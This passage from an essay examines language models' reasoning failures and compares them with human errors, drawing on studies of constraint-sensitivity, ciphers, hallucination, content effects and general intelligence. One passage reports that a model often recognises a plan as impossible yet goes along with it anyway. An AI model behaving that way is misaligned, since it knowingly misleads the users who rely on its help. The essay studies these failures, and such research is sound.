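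| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

When the choice was between walking and driving to a car wash 10 metres away, Qwen3-32B gave "walk" about 130 times the probability of "drive" ($e^{4.9} \approx 134$). It favoured walking at one kilometre and driving at two. The need to bring the car shifts the answer towards driving but doesn't settle it, as if the model were weighing that need against the short distance.

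GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer at every distance, but only because it had a weak preference for walking, even when coffee was 10 metres away, and a modest shift was enough to make it say "drive". Anyone who had seen only its answer to the original question would have thought it understood the constraint.

Li and colleagues made the models answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, so the curves show only snap judgements. A model that reasons first might recover, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it wrote down the task.

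### Testing with and without the constraint

A model that always recommends driving would pass the car-wash test. This may be why Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right ten times out of ten in Opper's test, although every other Gemini 2 model had failed on the first attempt. We can't tell from the original question whether it has this bias.

Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 everyday scenarios in pairs. In the Active version, a hidden constraint rules out the tempting option. In the Removed version, a small edit lifts the constraint and makes the tempting option the right one, for example by changing a couch that somebody has to move into a lamp. Their score is

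$$S = p(\text{Active}) - p(\text{Removed}),$$

where each $p$ is the share of attempts in which the model chose the option that the constraint calls for. A perfect model would score 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always chose the cautious option would score 1 − 1 = 0, and so would one that never did. The results, from July 2026, include these:

| | $p$(Active) | $p$(Removed) | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
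| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

A new group of raters would probably score lower than the human figure of 0.867, because the original raters' answers also decided which scenarios went into the test. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of its five raters agreed on the answer to each version, which removed the questions that divided people. Even so, nine of the ten models scored below 0.867, and the lead of the tenth, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is well within the margin of error.

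The stronger models now tend to make the opposite of the mistake that made the question famous. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually behaved as if the constraint still applied after the edit had removed it. This model would get a perfect score on ordinary accuracy tests because they don't include the Removed version.

Some models had also learned to handle the original kind of problem, in which an object has to be at the destination. On the 16 scenarios of this kind, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96% of the time. GPT-5.4 was right only 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the ten models said "drive" 46% of the time on average.

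The paired test also casts doubt on remedies like Jo's. Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models, including one to break the goal into steps, and only one of the twelve combinations reliably raised $S$, by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first left its Active score almost unchanged but made it apply constraints that weren't there five percentage points more often. Jo tested only the version of the question where driving is the right answer, so we can't tell whether the instruction improved the model's reasoning or just made it more likely to say "drive".

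### When the right answer is unlikely as text

Writing often pairs short distances with walking, and the car-wash error may be one case of a more general tendency. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted from the way language models are trained that the models would do better on tasks that are common in text and on answers that are probable as text. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer, because probability should make no difference there.

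A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "well" becomes "jryy". People on internet forums use that shift to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, and it is more than 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but it decoded the same sentence from a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

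*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that ciphers suit this purpose because they separate how hard a task is from how common it is. Moving each letter 12 places takes no more work than moving it 13, so difficulty can't explain why GPT-4 did worse with 12. GPT-4 also did better when the message was an ordinary sentence, decoding 51% of these and 13% of improbable strings of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

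A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's imperfect decoding favours the correct message over some familiar sentence by 20 to one, but the familiar sentence is 100 times as common in text. If the model combines the two, the familiar sentence comes out five times as likely as the correct message. If more careful decoding favours the correct message by 1,000 to one, the correct message comes out ten times as likely. On this account, better reasoning should reduce the errors, but some should remain where the right answer is very improbable.

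OpenAI trained its o1 model by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 handled rare versions of most tasks about as well as common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, and it tended to write more hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable. On a harder sorting task, it did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

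*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested the ciphers again, but on older models such as GPT-4o, which often confused the positions of "s" and "t" when the shift was 10. It is therefore unclear how much of this sensitivity the best models of 2026 retain. A model that can write and run a short program could avoid the problem entirely, a possible remedy that McCoy and colleagues suggest.

### Irrelevant details, one-way facts and miscounted letters

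In results published in 2025, researchers at Apple added irrelevant information to school word problems, and all the models they tested did substantially worse. In an example that Mitchell gives in The Yale Review, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 regardless of the kiwis' size, but a model that subtracts the five small ones gets 185. Nearly every number in a school problem is needed for the answer, so a system that has learned this pattern will tend to use the five as well.

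The same weakness appeared in more elaborate problems. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for plans that could not work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request included irrelevant distances, prices or times that made it look like a calculation problem. The more of these numbers a request contained, the less often the models pointed out that the plan was impossible.

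Another error is that a model can state some facts in only one direction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent's name, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For instance, it could say who Tom Cruise's mother was, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. This happens because training on a sentence that says Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer raises the probability of her name after his, but doesn't directly raise the probability of his name after hers, and few texts mention her first. A person who has just learned the fact can usually answer either question, and so can a model if the sentence is in its prompt. The difficulty arises when the model has to retrieve the fact from its weights. Developers can repair individual cases by also training on the reversed sentence, but the 2023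 result doesn't show how often current models fail in this way.

Miscounted letters have a simpler cause. A person reading "tiktoken" can see two k's, but a language model receives the word as three tokens, represented by numbers that don't show the letters. To count the k's, the network must have learned from other text which letters each token contains. Probability also affects the count. When McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a string of 30 letters to count, it answered correctly. When they gave it 29 letters, it again answered 30, which is a much more common number in writing.

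By September 2026 this error had nearly disappeared from simple tests. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on five letter-counting items, 100 times each. The models were right 80.3% of the time without written reasoning and 99.3% of the time with extensive reasoning. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition, so the other four must have averaged about 70% without reasoning.

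### Invented facts

Language models sometimes give a false date, a court case that never happened or a summary of a book that does not exist, all in the same confident prose as their correct answers. AI researchers call these errors hallucinations. A person asked for a stranger's birthday normally says they don't know.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) explains why pretraining produces such errors. A network can learn spelling and grammar from patterns that recur millions of times. But it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so that birthday has to appear in its training data. A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published can be used to estimate how often a model will be asked for a fact that was missing from its training data. If a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies and 50 of them are the only specimens of their species in the catch,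 the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught is about 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

The same reasoning works for facts. Suppose that a training text states birthdays 100,000 times, and that 20,000 of those statements concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. About 20% of further questions of the same kind will then concern people whose birthday the text never gave. A guess among 365 dates is almost always wrong, so a model that always names a date will be wrong at least about 20% of the time. In general,

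$$\text{error rate} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\text{facts that appear exactly once}}{\text{all statements of such facts}}.$$

The exact theorem subtracts correction terms, which are small when there are many possible wrong answers, the training text is large, and the model's probabilities match how often things occur in that text. The bound applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, not to sums or anything else a model can work out.

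It doesn't make invention inevitable either, because later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that sometimes abstains. The researchers propose deducting points for wrong answers. With a three-point penalty, a model that is 40% sure of its answer would average 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points by giving it, so it does better to abstain and score zero.

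Language models still invent facts in 2026. Mitchell lists confident summaries of non-existent books among the failures that have persisted as the systems advanced. Web search helps because the model can look up a rare fact instead of retrieving it from its weights, but it still has to detect when a search is needed.

### Repaired examples and recurring kinds

A model may stop making a famous error without getting much better at reasoning. After the car-wash question spread, any model trained on newer web pages could have seen it with its answer. Li and colleagues warn that this may have raised some Active scores. The kiwi problem is equally easy to find. If a model now answers one of these questions correctly, we learn little unless it also correctly answers new questions of the same kind.

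Newer models do better on new questions but still make mistakes. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions meant to be trivial for people, such as whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the solution or call the provider. GPT-4o, released in 2024, got 39.7% right and GPT-5.4 got 70.7%. The best of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, got 80.3%. Tang didn't measure how well people do, so it is unclear how far the models still trail them. On the five questions of the car-wash type, the models averaged 40%. Extended reasoning added only about three percentage points overall and lowered scores on some kinds of question, apparently because the models abandoned correct first answers.

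Newer models did worse still on the impossible plans devised by Wu and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined to carry out the plan in 54.8% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%, while eight of the 12 models did so in less than 30%. The researchers rewrote their questions until a strong model failed and kept the ones that made it fail, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary users meet such errors. Still, someone looking for new failures of this kind in 2026 could produce more than a thousand.

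Counting letters and forming unusual acronyms therefore look largely solved, at least for the best models. But models still overlook requirements, are misled by distracting details and invent facts, and these errors keep returning in new forms. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) similarly reports that developers can reduce biases in models' judgement in one setting only to see them return in another.

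When Wu and colleagues dropped the request for a plan and asked about the fact behind these recurring errors, the models usually answered correctly. Some had even mentioned the fact in their original answers. In 44% of cases, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 identified the plan as impossible but went along with it anyway. This supports the reply that the models' abilities are uneven, not absent. But much of what people mean by common sense is using the right knowledge without a prompt, and a model that must be asked how the car will get there has only part of that ability.

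### Why hard problems don't predict easy ones

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with the term "jagged intelligence" for this unevenness. People have uneven abilities too, but skill at one task usually helps predict skill at similar ones. A person who can prove a difficult theorem can nearly always add up a shopping bill, partly because people learn the easier skill first and keep using it in the harder one.

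A language model's abilities develop in a different order from a person's. How well it does seems to depend on how much relevant text it was trained on, whether developers could automatically reward correct answers, and whether the most familiar response is correct. Olympiad mathematics has plenty of relevant training text, and developers can reward correct answers automatically. The car-wash question needs no mathematics, but the familiar response to a short distance, walking, is wrong. People find the olympiad problem far harder, but this doesn't reliably predict which of the two a model will get right. Even among questions that seem easy to people, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning correctly answered all of Tang's questions about exponential growth but only 40% of those about what someone could see from a given position.

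Test scores are harder to interpret for language models than for people. An exam covers a small part of what a lawyer or doctor needs to know, and it works because people who do well on that part tend to do well on the rest. Mitchell points out that exams also rely on candidates not having memorised a large part of the internet. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its 2021 training cutoff and much worse on later ones, which suggests that many of the earlier problems were in its training data. McCoy and colleagues add that tests designed for people cover the abilities people care about, so they can miss weaknesses that no person has.

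An average score also doesn't show how consistently a model answers each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 74.3% correct on Tang's questions across repeated attempts, but it answered only about 58% of them correctly every time. Rankings can change when a test includes the right controls. Among the ten models Li and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the Active questions alone but fourth when their Removed versions also counted.

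Gans gives a mathematical reason why users may meet more errors than an average suggests. He compares a model to a bridge that is firm at its pylons, which stand for what the model knows, and sags between them. Suppose that half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is

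$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres}.$$

Doubling the number of pylons reduces the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge sags less, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer spans. If the pylons stand at random points, the span the walker is on is on average twice as long as the average span, however many pylons there are.

This is a theoretical model, not a measurement of any real system. It assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly, but developers can find out which tasks are popular and concentrate on those. It shows how a language model's scores can rise year after year while its failures remain just as unevenly distributed. Gans also finds that a language model that would otherwise be too unreliable may still be valuable to someone who knows where it is weak, since that person can avoid the long spans.

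## Do people fail in the same ways?

Psychologists have documented mistakes in human reasoning for decades without concluding that people can't think. If language models make the same mistakes, critics can't cite them as proof that the models lack general intelligence without saying the same about people. Whether the mistakes support the critics' argument therefore depends on how closely they match human ones, and several research groups compared the two in 2026.

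### Logic that changes with the subject

In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The solver has to turn over only the cards that could break the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Those are E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks it. Most people turn over E and 4, or E alone. But if the rule is that beer drinkers must be adults, and the cards show "beer", "cola" and the ages 35 and 15, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 15-year-old. The two puzzles have the same logical form, so someone who reasoned from the form alone would find them equally easy.

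Psychologists call such differences content effects. They occur even when people know the rule. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, by Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan, describes earlier work in which people who could explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones were slow to classify 798 and often called it odd. Many of those who classified it correctly still judged it "less even" than 400. The odd digits 7 and 9 presumably misled them, although only the last digit matters.

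### Soup, stew and paintings

Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 language models questions about everyday cause and effect. Each of the 433 questions had a blank and two possible ways to fill it. In one, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The right answer is colder, because the soup isn't on the stove. People chose the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored 92% when an action had its usual effect on an object, and 79% when a small change to the scenario meant the action had no effect.

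In a further set of questions that differed by a single noun, the answer for coffee on the table was correctly "colder" 79% of the time, but for stew it was "colder" less than 1% of the time. People were also about twice as likely to think the table got wet when an empty teapot was knocked over as when an empty jar was.

Some of these answers may be sensible guesses about an odd story. Storytellers rarely mention a stove that has nothing to do with the stew, so a reader may assume that Ali is heating the stew, and the researchers grant that their questions are somewhat ambiguous. This explanation is less plausible for questions about compass directions. If a painting is north of Ali, it is still north of Ali after he turns around. People answered only 58% of such questions correctly for nearby objects, and 64% for distant cities and landmarks.

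The models did worse on the same kinds of question that people did. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model that got 61% right, matched people most closely. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy, where 1 would be perfect. The resemblance was weaker for individual questions within a topic, but it held across the models, and word frequency didn't explain it. For example, both people and models easily handled soup on the stove but usually failed with soup on the table.

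Inattention or random guessing could have caused the human errors, so the researchers tested a second group and later retested each person on the questions they had missed. They estimated that missing a question once nearly quadrupled the odds of missing it again. Some participants also wrote out justifications for their wrong answers. The errors were only moderately consistent, and consistency varied by topic, but guessing can't explain them.

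Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for what inside the models produced the resemblance by examining attention heads, the components that carry out a transformer's attention mechanism. They ran a model on a question, replaced the activity of one head with its activity on a slightly different question, and measured how far the model's preference between the two answers moved. Some changes to the question, such as "painting" to "mountain", shouldn't affect the answer, while others, such as "north" to "south", should. They classed heads that responded more to the first kind of change as content-sensitive and heads that responded more to the second as abstraction-sensitive.

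When the researchers then switched off the most content-sensitive heads, the model's resemblance to people quickly declined. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. These results held across 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models make humanlike errors because they match patterns, even though they also represent the abstract structure of the questions.

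Removing content-sensitive heads also made the models less accurate, and these heads tend to be in early layers, whose output the later layers use. Some of the lost resemblance to people may therefore reflect general damage. The researchers could not run the same test on people, so the claim that people also match patterns is an inference from similar behaviour. Marcus and his co-authors object to that kind of inference when others use it to credit machines with intelligence.

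The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the questions right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, largely by avoiding mistakes that people often made. On these questions, the defence that people make the same mistakes therefore applies mainly to weaker models. DeepSeek-R1 did resemble people in one way, because it wrote longer reasoning for the questions that they found hard.

### Wrong rules for coloured grids

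A wrong choice between two options reveals little about how somebody reached it. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used more informative errors, from puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows usually two to five pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, cell by cell. In one puzzle, every shape becomes blue except the odd one out, which becomes red. In the most common wrong answer, the rightmost shape was red, following a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

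After removing apparent misclicks, the researchers had wrong answers from 1,387 people, and they tried to reproduce each answer with a small computer program. They started from a program for the correct rule, asked a language model to propose changes to a few of its lines, and kept an altered program only if running it produced the same wrong answer. This worked for 49% of the human errors. For two openly available models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, it worked for 51% to 63% of errors, depending on the model and how much reasoning the researchers allowed. About half of the errors by both people and models were thus consistent applications of a rule close to the right one.

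People and models also made similar mistakes, as both tended to simplify. On puzzles with human-written solutions, the programs that reproduced people's wrong answers were 19% shorter than the correct programs. The method favours shorter programs, but when the researchers used it to reproduce correct answers, it shortened the programs by only 5%. In GPT-OSS-120B, the tendency to simplify grew stronger as the researchers cut its reasoning.

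People and models also used rules that fitted only some of the examples. Such rules accounted for 21% of the reconstructed human errors and for 20% to 40% of the models' errors on the puzzles used to compare people with machines. People's partial rules fitted the first examples more often than the last, as if they had stopped checking once a rule seemed good enough. Among the models, only GPT-OSS-120B at its highest reasoning setting showed this pattern. In a small share of cases, the program fitted every example and still gave the "wrong" answer, so the solver had arguably made no mistake.

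LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors by the operations in the rebuilt programs. Given one human error and one machine error on the same puzzle, the classifiers picked out the machine's 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better with configurations that were less accurate than people, and couldn't reliably distinguish human errors from those of configurations that were more accurate.

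This need not contradict the finding that the best models resemble people least, because the two studies measured different things. One compared which questions people and models miss, and the other compared their wrong answers. The grid puzzles also show a difference on the first measure. How often people solved a puzzle correlated only weakly with how often a model did, at 0.30 to 0.34, whereas the model configurations correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. People and models mostly fail on different puzzles, but the mistakes they make are often similar.

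The similarity holds only for errors the method could reproduce. It could replace lines of a program but not add any, so it probably missed wrong rules more complicated than the right one. Several programs can also produce the same wrong answer, and none of them shows how a person or a model arrived at it.

### The same direction, different errors

Psychologists usually look for the direction of an effect, such as whether a distraction makes people less accurate. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 54 openly available models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. The models often showed effects in the same direction as people while making quite different errors. The table shows five of the paper's measures.

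| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "match" to an ordinary letter that doesn't match | 7% | 33% |
| Extra errors when a word conflicts with a colour | 5 points | 37 points |
| Repeating nine digits in order | 33% | 75% |
| Repeating three digits backwards | 96% | 61% |
| Answering correctly about someone's false belief | 98% | 77% |

The first row comes from a task in which participants see a series of letters and report whether the current one matches the letter two places back. Both people and models are more likely to say "match" wrongly when the letter appeared recently in a different position. But models also wrongly said "match" for a third of the letters that had not appeared recently. In the second task, participants see a colour word such as "red" with a conflicting colour and have to name the colour. The conflict makes both people and models less accurate, but models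 answered with the word instead of the colour 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

Nobody gave the text versions to people, so the change of format may explain some of these gaps. Hou and colleagues tested no closed commercial models, and only three of their models reasoned before answering. Those three were the only ones that distinguished true matches from misleading letters better than people did. Size helped less. Among the nine largest models, the excess errors from conflicting colours had almost disappeared, but false "match" answers were still common.

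Questions about other minds show a wider gap. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 8,000 questions in which the reader has to infer what somebody sees, knows, wants or feels. On one group of tasks, pairs of trained annotators agreed on over 90% of the answers, while 22 models averaged between 30% and 80%. On tasks about what another person can see, the annotators always agreed and the models averaged below 30%. An ordinary reader might score lower than these agreement rates, because agreement isn't the same as accuracy and the annotators helped to set the answer key. The model averages also include models from 2023. But GPT-5.1, one of the strongest models tested, scored only 62% on whether a person's view of something lets them know about it. It scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions, which young children learn to understand later.

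Memory is the clearest case of people and models failing differently. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people and nine models to repeat lists of digits. People managed 6.9 digits on average, and every model managed lists of 20. The researchers then told the models to imitate people with limited memories. Of the wrong lists the models then gave, 87% were the right length, compared with 55% of people's. The models typically got one or two digits in the middle wrong, which is unusual for a person. After getting one digit wrong, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for the models.

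In another version, the models could keep only four short notes and had to answer from those. Their average scores moved closer to people's, but they now tended to leave out the end of the list, and 94% of their errors were followed immediately by another. Models can therefore match people's scores while forgetting in different ways.

Even a very knowledgeable model can miss an easy question. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, by then an older model, answered 95% of the quiz questions correctly, while people averaged 42%. But when asked for the portable light whose name comes from the Ancient Greek for "torch", GPT-4o often said "torch", while two-thirds of human players correctly said "lantern".

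### What an error is evidence of

Suppose that a system either can reason or can only associate words, and that it has just made a mistake. Probability theory says how far the mistake should change our opinion:

$$\frac{P(\text{only associates} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{can reason} \mid \text{error})} = \frac{P(\text{error} \mid \text{only associates})}{P(\text{error} \mid \text{can reason})} \times \frac{P(\text{only associates})}{P(\text{can reason})}$$

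The first fraction on the right measures the strength of the evidence. As a made-up example, if a system that only associates words would miss a question 60% of the time and reasoners miss it 50% of the time, a miss multiplies the odds against reasoning by only 1.2. If reasoners miss it 3% of the time, a miss multiplies those odds by 20. Human content effects matter because they show that reasoners miss many more questions than critics tend to assume.

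Errors that people rarely make may be weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because the figure of 3% would come from tests on people, the only reasoners that everybody accepts. A reasoner with a different kind of memory and a different education might miss different questions. People do worse than the models at repeating digits, since hardly anybody can repeat a list of 20. Nobody concludes that people can't think, because a small short-term memory explains the failure. To show from a model's unusual errors that it doesn't think, critics would similarly have to rule out the possibility that the errors come from some limitation that leaves its reasoning intact.

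A model that works differently from a human mind can still fall short of human level. If it often misjudges who has seen what, it would be poor at teaching, negotiating or keeping secrets, whatever the cause. How far it falls short depends on how much work needs this ability and how often the model fails at it, and the strangeness of the failure to people doesn't indicate either reliably.

### Competence and performance

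Linguists distinguish competence (what a person knows) from performance (what the person does on a given occasion). A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. People generally apply this distinction to one another, and treat a wrong answer to an easy question as a slip. Critics of language models often don't apply it to machines, and instead treat success as memorisation and failure as proof that the ability was never there.

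Studdiford and Lupyan question whether people's errors can be excused as slips. They argue that sporadic slips would be weak evidence about competence, but their participants made the same errors repeatedly, and the models' results predicted which ones. They also accept that a person who gets the painting question wrong can step back and see the mistake. People seem to have the abstract knowledge but often answer without using it. The same may be true of a model that has abstraction-sensitive heads but whose answers depend mostly on its other heads.

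Repeating a question can show that an error isn't a momentary lapse, but a stable habit may still override knowledge that the system has. A better test is to make the task less demanding without giving away the answer, for example by giving people paper and more time, or giving models room to reason. If the errors then disappear, and don't return on new questions with different right answers, the system probably had the competence all along. New questions are needed because a hint may only push a model towards one answer, as it can with the car wash question.

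Hou and colleagues asked models how confident they were in their answers, and the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, models scored 0.57 and people scored 0.71. The researchers then used the probabilities that the models gave to the two possible answers instead of their stated confidence. For the 41 models where this worked best, the score was 0.76. These models contained information about which answers were likely to be right that their written reports did not convey.

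Betting gave a similar result. Gemma 3 27B correctly classified 87% of the letter strings in one task yet always placed the low bet. When the researchers swapped the A and B labels on the bets, 30 of 51 models nearly always chose the same letter, whatever the amount. The bets mostly reflected a preference for a letter, so they were poor evidence of what the models knew.

Evidence from inside a network can reveal more than its answers do, as it did with Othello-GPT's record of the board. If a model contains a record of who has seen what but doesn't use it when answering, the failure is one of performance. If repeated searches find no such record, and the model fails however researchers phrase the question, a lack of competence becomes the better explanation.

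The difference affects how large the remaining jump is. Developers may be able to fix a failure of performance with more reasoning, better training or an outside tool, whereas a missing competence may require a new idea. GPT-5.1's 62% on seeing and knowing could reflect either, because Tong and colleagues told the models to answer with just an option letter. If the model scored close to the annotators' level on new stories when allowed to reason first, that would point to a failure of performance. If it still failed, its defenders could always suggest some other obstacle, but an ability is useless if no prompt, tool or further training can bring it out.

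## Is there more to intelligence than calculation?

Everything a language model does is arithmetic on lists of numbers. People who say intelligence is more than calculation may mean that it has many parts, that some of it doesn't consist of following rules, or that no computer could produce some of it. If intelligence has many parts, the size of the jump depends on how much work the missing ones take. If some of it isn't rule-following, the size depends largely on whether learning from examples can take the place of rules. If some of it can't be computed, no amount of work on ordinary computers will be enough.

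### Many intelligences or one

The Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner set out his theory of multiple intelligences in 1983. He defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems or to make something that at least one culture values. In ASCD's *The First Seven. . . and the Eighth* (1997), an interview for teachers, he lists eight kinds: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic (using the body skilfully), interpersonal (understanding others), intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalist (distinguishing kinds of plants, animals and other things). The theory grew out of his work with stroke patients. Some lose their musical ability but can still talk, and others lose language but can still sing. Gardner reasons that if intelligence were a single thing, nobody could lose one ability and keep the rest.

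If he is right, a model's success at writing and mathematics says little about the other six. But there is also a long record of evidence that human abilities go together. The psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between tests at 0.45 to 0.50. A single general factor, a statistical summary of what the tests have in common, accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's scores. In the simplest case, where each of $K$ tests has the same correlation $r$ with every other, one common method gives the factor a share of

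$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}.$$

For five tests, the factor's share is 60% if $r$ is 0.5 and 20% if the tests are unrelated, so even a meaningless factor has a share above zero.

Gardner (2026), in *Multiple Intelligences in 2026*, says that strength in language, logic or spatial thinking doesn't predict strength or weakness in the other two. The correlations between these abilities contradict this, though a person can still be much better at one than another, since a correlation of 0.5 means that one score accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. Gardner would merge two intelligences if he became convinced that they were highly correlated, but he also says that no experiment or set of experiments could prove his theory right or wrong. The theory as a whole therefore predicts no particular failure in machines, but researchers can test a machine on each ability in his list.

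Psychologists disagree about what the general factor is. Krakauer (2026) reviews the main explanations in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Others think that each test draws on many small processes, and that any two tests share some of them. Still others think that abilities help one another develop, as reading might build the vocabulary that makes later reading easier. On the last two accounts, the factor summarises a mind but does not cause anything in it.

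None of these explanations has to apply to machines. People share a brain design and grow up using all their abilities together, whereas an engineer can build a program that only plays chess. But scores on different tests correlate more strongly among language models than among people. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 and a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

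These figures partly reflect the choice of tests. Ilić and Gignac did not test spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and verbal tests correlate more strongly in people too, at 0.55 to 0.60. Newer models also tend to be better than older ones at everything. Krakauer found that the general factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, and 77% after removing the steady improvement over time.

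Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised. The factor's share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those from the following six months. But each group had only seven models, so one or two unusual ones could account for the drop. After removing the general factor, he found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24, and concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. The average is not evidence of a trade-off, because the method itself produces such a figure. When five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

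The general factor describes how models differ from one another and doesn't measure how far they are from people. If every language model scored zero at folding laundry, the factor would be as strong as before, because the models wouldn't differ on that task. The studies do suggest that developers who improve a model on some text-based tests usually improve it on others. That makes the jump look smaller for abilities that such tests cover, but its size for other abilities remains unknown. Pothos and Widdows (2025) point out in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that schools and test designers have long preferred written demonstrations of intelligence, and that this has affected how people judge machines.

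### Know-how

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who warned of the first-step fallacy, published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. AI researchers at the time mostly tried to write down facts and rules for a program to reason with. Dreyfus argued that this would never reproduce everyday skill, because a rule does not specify when it applies. A driver may learn to keep a certain distance from the car in front, but the right distance changes on ice or in a traffic jam. A second rule could cover these cases, but it would have exceptions of its own. People don't need an endless series of rules because they can see what a situation calls for, an ability Dreyfus attributed to their having bodies, needs and a shared way of life.

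In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how learners outgrow rules. A new driver changes gear at the speeds the instructor gave, but with experience does it by feel. The brothers also had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. He can't have had much attention left for working out his moves, so he presumably recognised good ones. The result is evidence that skilled play doesn't depend on conscious calculation, but the brain could still be calculating unconsciously.

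Much of this argument doesn't apply to language models. People write the rules for a neural network's arithmetic and for adjusting its weights, but nobody writes it a rule about when to change gear. AlphaGo's ability to pick out promising moves looks a lot like the intuition that Dreyfus said programs lacked.

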